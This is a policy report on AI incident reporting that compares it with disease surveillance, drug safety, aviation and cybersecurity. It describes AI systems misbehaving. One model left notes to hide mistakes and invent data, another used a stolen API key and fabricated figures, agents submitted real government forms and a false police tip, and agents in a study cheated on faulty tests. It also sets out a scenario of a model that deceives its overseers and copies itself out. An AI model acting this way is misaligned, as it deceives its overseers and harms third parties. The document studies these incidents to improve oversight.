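A week later, other security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv. The company had filed no formal report with the EU's AI Office about RubyGems or the wiki. If OpenAI's account is right, the RubyGems activity may not have been a serious incident, but outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI has the agents' logs.

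Both discoveries depended on traces the agents had left on other people's websites. For example, the researchers reconstructed deleted wiki pages from the edit history.

#### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published six cases of models misbehaving during training and evaluation, the earliest from October 2025. It found that about 2% of the internal summaries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training contained instructions to its future self to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model found someone's API key, a kind of password for software, on GitHub, used it without permission and then made up earnings figures. OpenAI warned that the six cases are examples and do not show how often models misbehave (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

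OpenAI also set itself a deadline of six business days to publish an incident that is "ready for disclosure", and 12 for one that needs a closer look. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, go on a slower track. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no formal standard and OpenAI wanted to help set one.

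Some American state laws set shorter deadlines for critical incidents, but Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definition of one. OpenAI's limits cover milder cases too, though OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the breach involved another organisation, so it would probably have gone on the slower track. A deadline that starts when the company first suspects an incident would be harder to stretch, even if it required only a two-line notice to the victim.

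The six cases are evidence against a purely cynical view of AI companies. Outsiders had almost no chance of finding the notes inside GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, so on that view we would expect OpenAI to stay silent, but it published them. However, it did so 12 days after the wiki report, when it was already under criticism and had promised a framework, so appearing candid may have helped the company a good deal.

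#### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic made its October disclosures without prompting from outsiders. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

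The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and a few days later it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. This was a mild result for Anthropic, and treating a company mildly when it reports its own failures should encourage others to report theirs. It is less clear how the government could enforce immediate disclosure, since the incident practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

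In another of the cases, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. It sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Stronger incentives to look for such incidents might have led Anthropic to find it sooner, whereas changing its incentives to report them would not have.

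Three of the seven incidents in the table became public because of outsiders. We can't use that share to estimate how often companies hide incidents, because any incident a company hid successfully would not be in the table.

### Which remedies would change the decision

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the model. The table starts from the earlier values, where reporting is the better choice if the chance of discovery exceeds 0.75. The sizes of the changes are invented.

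| Remedy | What it changes | Example | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Lowers the cost of exposure | C falls from 100 to 80 | 0.70 |
| Help for those who report | Raises the benefit | H rises from 10 to 30 | 0.58 |
| Fines | Raise the penalty | P rises from 20 to 60 | 0.56 |
| Whistleblower protection | Raises the chance of discovery | q rises | Still 0.75, but easier to reach |
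| Independent detection | Raises the chance of discovery | q rises | Still 0.75, but easier to reach |

A safe harbour is a promise that companies that report early and honestly will face lighter legal consequences. GovAI recommends that governments pilot one. Aviation has long run a confidential scheme on a similar principle, and hospitals offer some evidence too. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the policy may not have caused the decline, but it did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers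 tend to fear.

For AI companies, a safe harbour would remove only the legal risk of reporting. Customers could still leave and the share price could still fall, unless the regulator also kept the report confidential for a time. A safe harbour could also protect a company from the consequences of its own carelessness. A sensible pilot would limit the regulator's fines but leave victims free to claim compensation, and would apply only to companies that reported within days and preserved their logs.

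Protecting whistleblowers makes secrets harder to keep. Jiang Yanyong's letter is the obvious example of whistleblowing in public health. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American firms in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. This suggests that payment matters as well as protection from dismissal. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks, and it offers no reward.

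Employees also need to know where they may take a concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Most companies forbid leaks to the press, and such a ban does not stop employees from going to a regulator. But it makes an official channel more important, because an engineer who noticed something like the Medicare breach could be fired for telling a journalist.

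Of these remedies, fines alone have the weakest support. They work only if someone discovers the unreported incident, and a company that can be fined for failing to report what it knows has a reason to avoid finding out about incidents. A regulator could reduce that problem by also punishing companies that keep no logs or never search them. It could also treat a long silence as suspicious, as trading partners do in Malani and Laxminarayan's model. For example, if three of a testing firm's four clients have reported a breach, the regulator should ask the fourth why it has not.

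Independent detection worked best in 2026, since outsiders exposed the wiki posts and the RubyGems and Gemini cases. It works much less well for events that never leave a company's computers, where only staff or resident inspectors could make discovery more likely.

Helping those who report gets the least attention in AI policy, although the meningitis data suggest it can work. African governments had a reason to report outbreaks once a report could bring them vaccine. An AI company that reports an incident today gets nothing comparable. A government institute could offer to help trace what an AI agent did, warn other organisations it might have reached, and tell the company in confidence whether its rivals had seen the same failure. With that last service, four developers would have learned in July that they shared a problem with one supplier.

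## Who acts on a warning, and how much time do they have?

Early warning pays in an epidemic because infections multiply. Suppose a new disease starts with one case and the number doubles every five days. After 40 days there are 256 cases. Officials who detected the outbreak 15 days sooner would face only 32, or one-eighth as many, with far fewer contacts to trace. The general formula is:

share of cases remaining = 2^(−days gained ÷ doubling time)

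| Doubling time | Cases left if detected 5 days sooner | Cases left if detected 15 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 31% | 3% |
| 5 days | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20 days | 84% | 59% |

The current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began in February 2026, three months before officials declared it, and doctors mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, and a laboratory identified the Bundibugyo species of the virus on 15 May (WHO, *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK*, 2026). Health Policy Watch reported that samples had to travel 1,700 km to Kinshasa, which had the country's only laboratory able to test for that species. Once officials declared the outbreak, WHO delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours.

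By 2 December there were 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Neighbouring Uganda ended its own outbreak after 20 cases and two deaths (CIDRAP's *WHO, Africa CDC urge scale-up of efforts to contain Ebola outbreak*). Late detection only partly explains the toll, because eastern Congo also has armed conflict and deep mistrust of health workers, and no licensed vaccine exists for Bundibugyo virus.

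The number of cases prevented by acting a day sooner also changes as an outbreak develops. In early August Congo was confirming about 75 cases a day, and from then until December it averaged about 73. At that pace, acting 15 days sooner would prevent roughly 1,100 cases, which is a lot of people but less than a tenth of the total. A day gained in the spring would have prevented the most cases, but nobody knew then that there was an outbreak.

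### Do AI failures grow like this?

Many AI faults do not need to spread from person to person, as an infectious disease can. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage some of their worst ideas. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and the fault could reach them directly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), some of its testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

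Harm from a fault like this grows roughly in proportion to time and use. In the invented example of a chatbot whose bad medical advice injured one user a day for 30 days, finding the fault 15 days sooner would have halved the injuries to 15, whereas the same 15 days cut the cases in the epidemic example by seven-eighths. But harm from such a fault starts at full scale, so there is no early period in which a few cases can serve as a warning.

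Unlike a health department, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can remove a hazard everywhere at once by switching the model off or going back to an earlier version. This stops new harm but does not help people who have already followed bad advice, and it may disrupt customers who depend on the model.

Other AI failures could spread from machine to machine. The Toronto researchers' experimental worm spread this way, using models that anyone can download. In AISI's July test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. Neither example shows how fast bad behaviour might spread through a large group of agents working normally.

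### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, making its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

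In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing code their teammates had submitted. Software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for about 80% of the agents.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
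| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to early warning. The same message worked well before the system had approved the cheat and poorly afterwards. Detecting cheats was also not enough, because the AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 but left them in the shared file, where other agents read them.

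In one experiment, a third of agents (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty and gave them no example of cheating. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

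To study how cheating spreads on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, roughly doubling every two rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

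Copying the planted cheater can't explain all of this apparent contagion. The cheater's six neighbours made up at most 3% of the agents free to choose, but 11% cheated in the first round after it did. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had.

The habit was also easier to stop than an infection. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting new agents with a clean record may therefore be an effective control, though Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the file would stop other agents from copying it.

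Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating might spread more slowly in a network that mixed models, but each of Vaid's networks used only one model. All the tasks were programming problems, so it is unclear whether more dangerous behaviour, such as attacking outside systems, would spread as easily.

### How GOARN sends help

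Health authorities can call on outside specialists when they cannot handle an outbreak alone. Before 2000, many organisations sent their own teams, sometimes with chaotic results. In April 2000, WHO brought 121 representatives of 67 institutions to Geneva, where they agreed to create the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). The network now has more than 310 members, including public health institutes, universities, laboratories and charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières.

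Salmon and Effler (2025), in *Twenty-four years of response*, describe how a request becomes a deployment:

1. WHO, a government or another health organisation raises an alert.
2. The affected country works out with WHO what help it needs.
3. A request goes out online to a contact person at each member institution. It describes the outbreak, the skills needed, the urgency and the likely length of the job.
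4. Institutions offer suitable staff, and WHO briefs those selected before they leave.
5. The experts work with the national authorities, usually for four to six weeks.

The home institution keeps paying its expert's salary and finds someone to cover their normal work. Between 2000 and 2024, GOARN sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations, an average of about 20 per operation, for an average of 33 days each. In the Western Pacific, the region Salmon and Effler studied most closely, half of the deployments were for epidemiology and surveillance.

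GOARN's first large operation came within six months. On 8 October 2000, a hospital and district officials in Gulu, in northern Uganda, told the health ministry about an unusual fever that was killing patients and staff. About a week later, a laboratory in South Africa identified Ebola. Uganda set up national and district task forces to run the response, and WHO coordinated the foreign teams through GOARN.

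The CDC opened a field laboratory in one of Gulu's two main hospitals, so doctors no longer had to send samples abroad and wait for results. Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, call this the first successful use of such a laboratory for rapid diagnosis. The laboratory also tested patients from a second cluster in Masindi, 170 km to the south. Health workers followed nearly 5,000 contacts for 21 days each, according to Okware and colleagues' *An Outbreak of Ebola in Uganda* (2002). The outbreak caused 425 cases and 224 deaths. Uganda declared it over on 27 February 2001, 42 days after the last case.

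Nobody can say how many of those lives GOARN saved, because Uganda's own staff did most of the tracing and there was no similar outbreak without foreign help to compare it with. GOARN's clearest contribution was the field laboratory. Later teams built mobile versions, including two for the 2005 Marburg virus outbreak in Angola.

GOARN goes only where a government invites it, so it can't help with an outbreak that a government is hiding. Its members also lost a source of early information when the revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, WHO stopped circulating a weekly list of outbreaks it was still trying to verify because of the new confidentiality requirements.

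AI has no equivalent of GOARN, although one could use the same division of labour. A victim such as Hugging Face could request help, and universities, security firms and testing organisations could lend staff who had agreed the terms in advance. Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the company under investigation or one of its rivals. GOARN itself is short of the relevant skills. At a 2026 meeting, its Western Pacific members listed cybersecurity among the gaps they wanted to fill, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026).

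### What governments did with the warning about COVID-19

On 30 January 2020, WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, the highest alert the Regulations then allowed. Fewer than 100 cases were known outside China. By 11 March there were about 37,000, a doubling roughly every five days, although some of the increase came from wider testing.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month" in its report, *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021). Too many governments waited to take serious action until their hospitals were filling up. But some countries, mostly in Asia, used the time to prepare tests and trace contacts.

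The Panel also thought WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, on 22 January. At that rate of growth, an extra week helps a good deal, but only if governments act. Most governments wasted about four weeks after the declaration. It obliged them to do very little, and many had no agreed measures that it would trigger automatically.

### Who can withdraw an AI system?

Governments and companies have acted quickly on AI when they knew who was operating it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations. Abraham and colleagues attribute the quick response to how the industry is organised, with a few companies running identifiable fleets under government permits.

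Cruise took longer to halt its cars. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in an October 2023 crash, and Cruise stopped operating driverless cars nationwide two days later. Officials said the company had not at first shown them video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A regulator that can withdraw a permit still needs to know what happened.

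A company can withdraw a chatbot from a country just as fast. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company cut off ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after making changes. The order was about privacy, but it shows that a regulator with no special power over AI can use a general law against a hosted model.

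Deepfake software is much harder to withdraw. People had copied the tools thousands of times on GitHub before any authority was ready to act, and no company can recall those copies. Governments can still put pressure on the platforms where deepfakes spread. Abraham and colleagues found that their measure of deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after broader steps such as the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence, because few deepfake incidents had been recorded by 2020 and other things were changing too. Still, a platform can plausibly remove a video more easily than a legislature can remove software from people's computers.

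### Who would respond to an AI emergency today?

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues imagined an emergency in which withdrawing an AI system might come too late. A company's AI system speeds up its research two- or threefold, and the next version speeds it up tenfold. Tests suggest the new version is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety team fears it will soon break out and copy itself to a remote data centre. The company keeps using it because it fears a less careful rival will overtake it. Some employees are worried about national security but don't know whom in government to tell.

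A company can shut down an AI system until the system copies itself. After that, somebody has to find every copy, like tracing cases in an epidemic, and the copies may resist. All the useful time to act therefore comes before there is any harm to report. Wasil and colleagues noted that AI risks did not appear in the US government's National Preparedness Report. They recommended plans, drills, a clear division of work between departments, and a way to send urgent warnings to other countries. They also wanted better protection for model weights, since a government has far fewer options once someone has stolen them.

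The White House addressed part of this in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It told NIST to work with industry to include AI in incident response teams' standards and equipment, and called for CISA's guides to handling cyber-attacks to cover AI. It also proposed a centre where companies could share information about AI security threats. These steps would help most when an AI incident resembles an ordinary cyber-attack. The plan did not specify which official could order a developer to stop a model that was acting on its own.

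The incidents of 2026 exposed that gap. The White House has since begun designing a process for incidents, but the federal practices published so far are voluntary. The table shows who could act in the meantime.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop a hosted model, cut its access and save the logs | May not know what its model is doing, and cannot recall downloaded weights |
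| The victim | Close the weakness, replace passwords and call the police | Often cannot tell whose model is responsible |
| FBI and CISA | Investigate a crime (FBI) and help the victim recover (CISA) | CISA generally needs a private victim's consent |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports of critical incidents | SB 53 gives it no power to withdraw a model |
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test a model, and ask for its restriction, withdrawal or recall | The process is slow, and its reach over unreleased models is disputed |
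| AISI | Test models and advise the government | Began without legal powers over companies |

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the EU the closest thing to a recall power written for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. But the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only about two days, which was too short for a legal procedure or a visiting team of experts, like those GOARN sends, to stop it.

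In practice, the organisation running the computers has acted first, as AISI and Hugging Face did in July. The quickest improvement would be to make sure an outsider's warning can reach, at any hour, someone at the developer who is allowed to stop a model. Officials could test this with a simple drill. Someone would report at three in the morning that an unidentified AI agent was attacking a hospital, and the organisers would time how long it took to find the company responsible and shut the agent down.

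## Would drug-safety, aviation or cybersecurity reporting be a better model?

Unlike measles, an AI system has a maker, who can often withdraw it. In that respect it is more like a medicine, an aircraft or a computer program. Each of those already has a way of collecting reports, and people designing a reporting system for AI have studied all three.

### Drug safety

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which nobody had tested for safety, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress began requiring evidence of safety the next year, and in 1962 it made drug companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). Doctors and patients may also report voluntarily. The reports go into a database long known as FAERS, which the FDA now calls the Adverse Event Monitoring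 System.

Trials before approval involve too few people, for too short a time, to reveal every side effect, so these later reports matter. But they have the same gap as the AI incident databases, because they do not show how many people took the drug without harm. Analysts therefore compare reports about one drug with reports about others. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines a common measure, the reporting odds ratio, which shows whether a reaction is unusually common among the reports about one drug. Here is an example with invented figures.

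| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 90 | 8,910 |

reporting odds ratio = (40 ÷ 960) ÷ (90 ÷ 8,910) ≈ 4.1

The odds that a report concerns liver injury are about four times as high for drug A as for the other drugs. The 95% confidence interval depends mainly on the smallest numbers in the table:

exp(ln 4.125 ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/90 + 1/8,910)) ≈ 2.8 to 6.0

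The whole interval is above 1, so an analyst would probably treat this as a signal and investigate.

An official who received complaints about many chatbots could use the same calculation to see whether self-harm made up an unusual share of the complaints about one of them. The official would not need the usage figures that companies keep private. If twice as many people used the chatbot and complaints of every kind doubled, the ratio would stay the same.

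The ratio can still be misleading. If a newspaper story about drug A and liver injury doubled only the liver reports, from 40 to 80, the ratio would double to about 8.3 even if nobody else had been hurt. It would also double if liver reports stayed at 40 but the company halved the drug's other side effects and reports of them fell to 480. Tan and colleagues warn that analysts who test thousands of drug-reaction pairs one at a time will also find many signals by chance.

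Signals from the FDA's database often lead to action. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), by Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues, identified 603 potential signals from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and 78% of those, or roughly 320, led to regulatory action, according to HealthDay News (2022). It is less clear how many of these actions were justified. For signals from 2014 and 2015, the study found supporting published research for only about a third of the FDA's actions. None had support from public assessments by Sentinel, the FDA's own programme for searching insurance claims, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Either the FDA relies on evidence it has not published or it should evaluate signals more fully.

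Most adverse drug reactions are never reported, which is the main weakness of drug-safety reporting. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% went unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Even severe reactions can be missed. Over six years, Canada's reporting programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin blister and peel off and many patients die, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Legally requiring manufacturers to report reactions does little to fix this, because they can report only the reactions they are told about.

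The FDA already applies a similar system to AI in medicine. By January 2026 it had authorised more than 1,350 medical devices that use AI, as Price (2026) notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*. Their makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Boris Babic and colleagues studied the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that 98% concerned five devices. Most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Almost a third of reports on medical devices of all kinds arrived late, usually by more than six months.

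Price also points to a problem that better compliance would not solve. The system collects reports of individual failures, but medical AI can also fail by becoming slightly worse for a whole group of patients. When COVID-19 changed who was in hospital, software that predicted sepsis became much less accurate. A doctor treating one patient might never notice the decline. Finding it requires regularly measuring the software's performance, which is closer to what a sentinel clinic does for flu.

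### Aviation

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong height and passes too close to another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody else notices. American pilots have been able to report such mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, and air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it too.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, has NASA run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports against the people who file them. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, it will not suspend the pilot's licence, provided the pilot reported the violation within ten days and has no other recent violations. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes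 or accidents.

By 2023 the system had received more than 2 million reports, or about 40,000 a year, according to Wei and Heim. It regularly warns the industry about hazards and has produced information not available elsewhere. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, so we can't tell how many accidents the reports prevented.

Near misses are valuable partly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite one hospital's records, in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that studied only major harm would have had very few incidents to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI.

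Aviation also shows that reporting can capture most events when many people can report the same one. The FAA keeps a separate record of collisions with birds and other animals, and a study estimated that it captures 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. At least ten other reporting systems add to the main one. Drug-safety reporting captures a much smaller share of side effects, but a side effect is much harder to recognise than a bird in an engine, and many AI failures will be closer to side effects in this respect.

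The confidential system has proved hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a version for trains, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Evidently, having a neutral agency run the system is not enough to keep companies involved if they see no benefit in taking part.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. Many industries use their models, so reports would come from a much wider range of people than in aviation. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A regulator that worked as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might start to serve the companies' interests.

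The immunity would need a different design. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but AI engineers don't need a licence to work. The nearest equivalent would be whistleblower protection, along with a reporting channel that kept the engineer's name from the employer. Anonymity would be difficult in a small team, where a description of the incident could identify the person who reported it.

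Europe's aviation rules are a more promising precedent because they combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection for people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats them as evidence that the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a related proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from legal liability and create independent investigators.

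In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of serious transport accidents, but it cannot regulate the companies involved. It relies heavily on flight recorders, which airlines must install before any accident happens. An AI equivalent would therefore have to begin with rules about which logs to keep.

### Cybersecurity

In November 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and disrupted military and university computers. The Pentagon's research agency then funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as CERT/CC. The centre helps with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which involves privately warning a program's owner about a flaw. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to adapt this practice for dangerous AI capabilities. CERT/CC usually tells the public about the flaw after 45 days, whether or not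 a fix is ready, which gives the owner a reason to fix it quickly.

This approach deals with a hazard before it hurts anyone, and the person who finds the flaw does not have to work for the company. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has used similar warnings on a large scale, telling more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems in a pilot that began in 2022. Gailmard and colleagues cite the agency's figure of more than 3 million weaknesses dealt with as a result, but this does not show how many attacks were prevented.

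AI flaws are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and check that the error is gone. If a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous advice, its developer may make the advice rarer without eliminating it, so it is unclear when the flaw counts as fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning.

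A flaw may also affect several companies at once. Researchers have found that a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, can work on many others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for a way to send such findings to every company that may need to act. It also notes that companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that would reveal these flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testers.

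Flaw disclosure is also the wrong channel for an attack that has already happened, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia showed. Cybersecurity has separate rules that require companies to report breaches. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring these reports to go to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care.

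The wording of those laws mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. California's SB 53 leaves a similar loophole because it does not define "materially".

### What the comparative studies recommend

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares incident reporting in health care, transport and cybersecurity. The paper, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry, and reports from the public. A single national framework would set minimum standards, and an independent agency would investigate serious cases.

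Their most striking evidence for compulsory reporting comes from hospitals in New York State. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received only 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The gap is too large to ignore, but it exaggerates the effect of making reports compulsory because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

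Bommasani and colleagues also favour a mixed system, in which reporting is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They would start with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports do not overwhelm officials, then widen it as officials learn more. They acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. Gailmard and colleagues reach much the same conclusions, but several of them also worked on the California report, so their agreement is not independent support.

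California passed SB 53 a few months after that report, with a short list of reportable incidents. The Hugging Face breach later fell outside that list, which shows why officials need the power to widen it quickly, though not that starting narrowly was wrong. Bommasani and colleagues also suggested in the report that the state might excuse developers from compulsory reporting if they tested their models well before release and published a summary. That suggestion looks weaker now, because the breach happened during a test.

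Wei and Heim examined nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table applies them to the three systems above.

| Choice | Drug safety | Confidential aviation reports | Flaw disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, backed by a regulator's powers | Learning | Repair |
| Who reports to whom | Makers, doctors and patients to the FDA | Aviation staff to NASA | The finder to the owner, sometimes through a coordinator |
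| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Security |
| How far the risk has developed | Harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | A flaw, ideally before anyone exploits it |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for makers | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary |
| Anonymity | The public does not see names | NASA removes names | The owner often knows who the finder is |
| What follows | Analysis, warnings and sometimes withdrawal | Safety alerts | A fix, then publication |

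A reporting system's goal affects most of the other design choices. People are less willing to describe their own mistakes to an agency that might fine them, so one system rarely works well for both learning and punishment. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one purpose.

Having several systems can lead to overlapping requirements, as it has in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 sets of reporting rules. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem by taking reports of oil spills and railway accidents in one place and passing them to the right agency. An AI centre could do the same, provided it kept engineers' confidential reports away from the officials who impose fines.

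Governments would still need to require companies to pass on what their customers tell them. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A government that relied on people contacting it directly would miss most complaints about chatbots.

*Beyond Training* finds that aviation is the most useful precedent for reporting incidents and drug safety the most useful for monitoring what AI can do, but that neither is a complete template. The ratings below are judgements about AI, not results from any of these studies, and include disease surveillance for comparison.

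| Task | Disease surveillance | Drug safety | Aviation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harms | Best: doctors report harm they did not cause, and sentinel clinics can supply a rate | Good: makers must report and regulators can withdraw a product, but most cases go unreported | Fair: investigators find causes well, but few AI harms are as obvious as a crash | Fair: breach laws cover attacks, but not most other injuries |
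| Unknown harms | Good: a single rumour can reveal something new, if someone can check it | Best: people can report any reaction, and an unusual ratio points to a product | Fair: staff can describe any hazard, but users and victims are mostly outside the system | Weak: someone must recognise the flaw before reporting it |
| Near misses | Weak: an exposed person who stays well is not usually a case | Weak: most reports begin with a reaction | Best: staff can admit a harmless mistake with little fear of punishment | Fair: a failed attack can reveal a flaw, but the target may tell nobody |
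| Hidden hazards | Fair: officials can test water and animals, but not a private model without access | Weak: reports begin only after people take the drug | Good: insiders can describe dangers that outsiders cannot see | Best: outsiders look for flaws before anyone is hurt, though unreleased models need something like the rules for pathogen laboratories |
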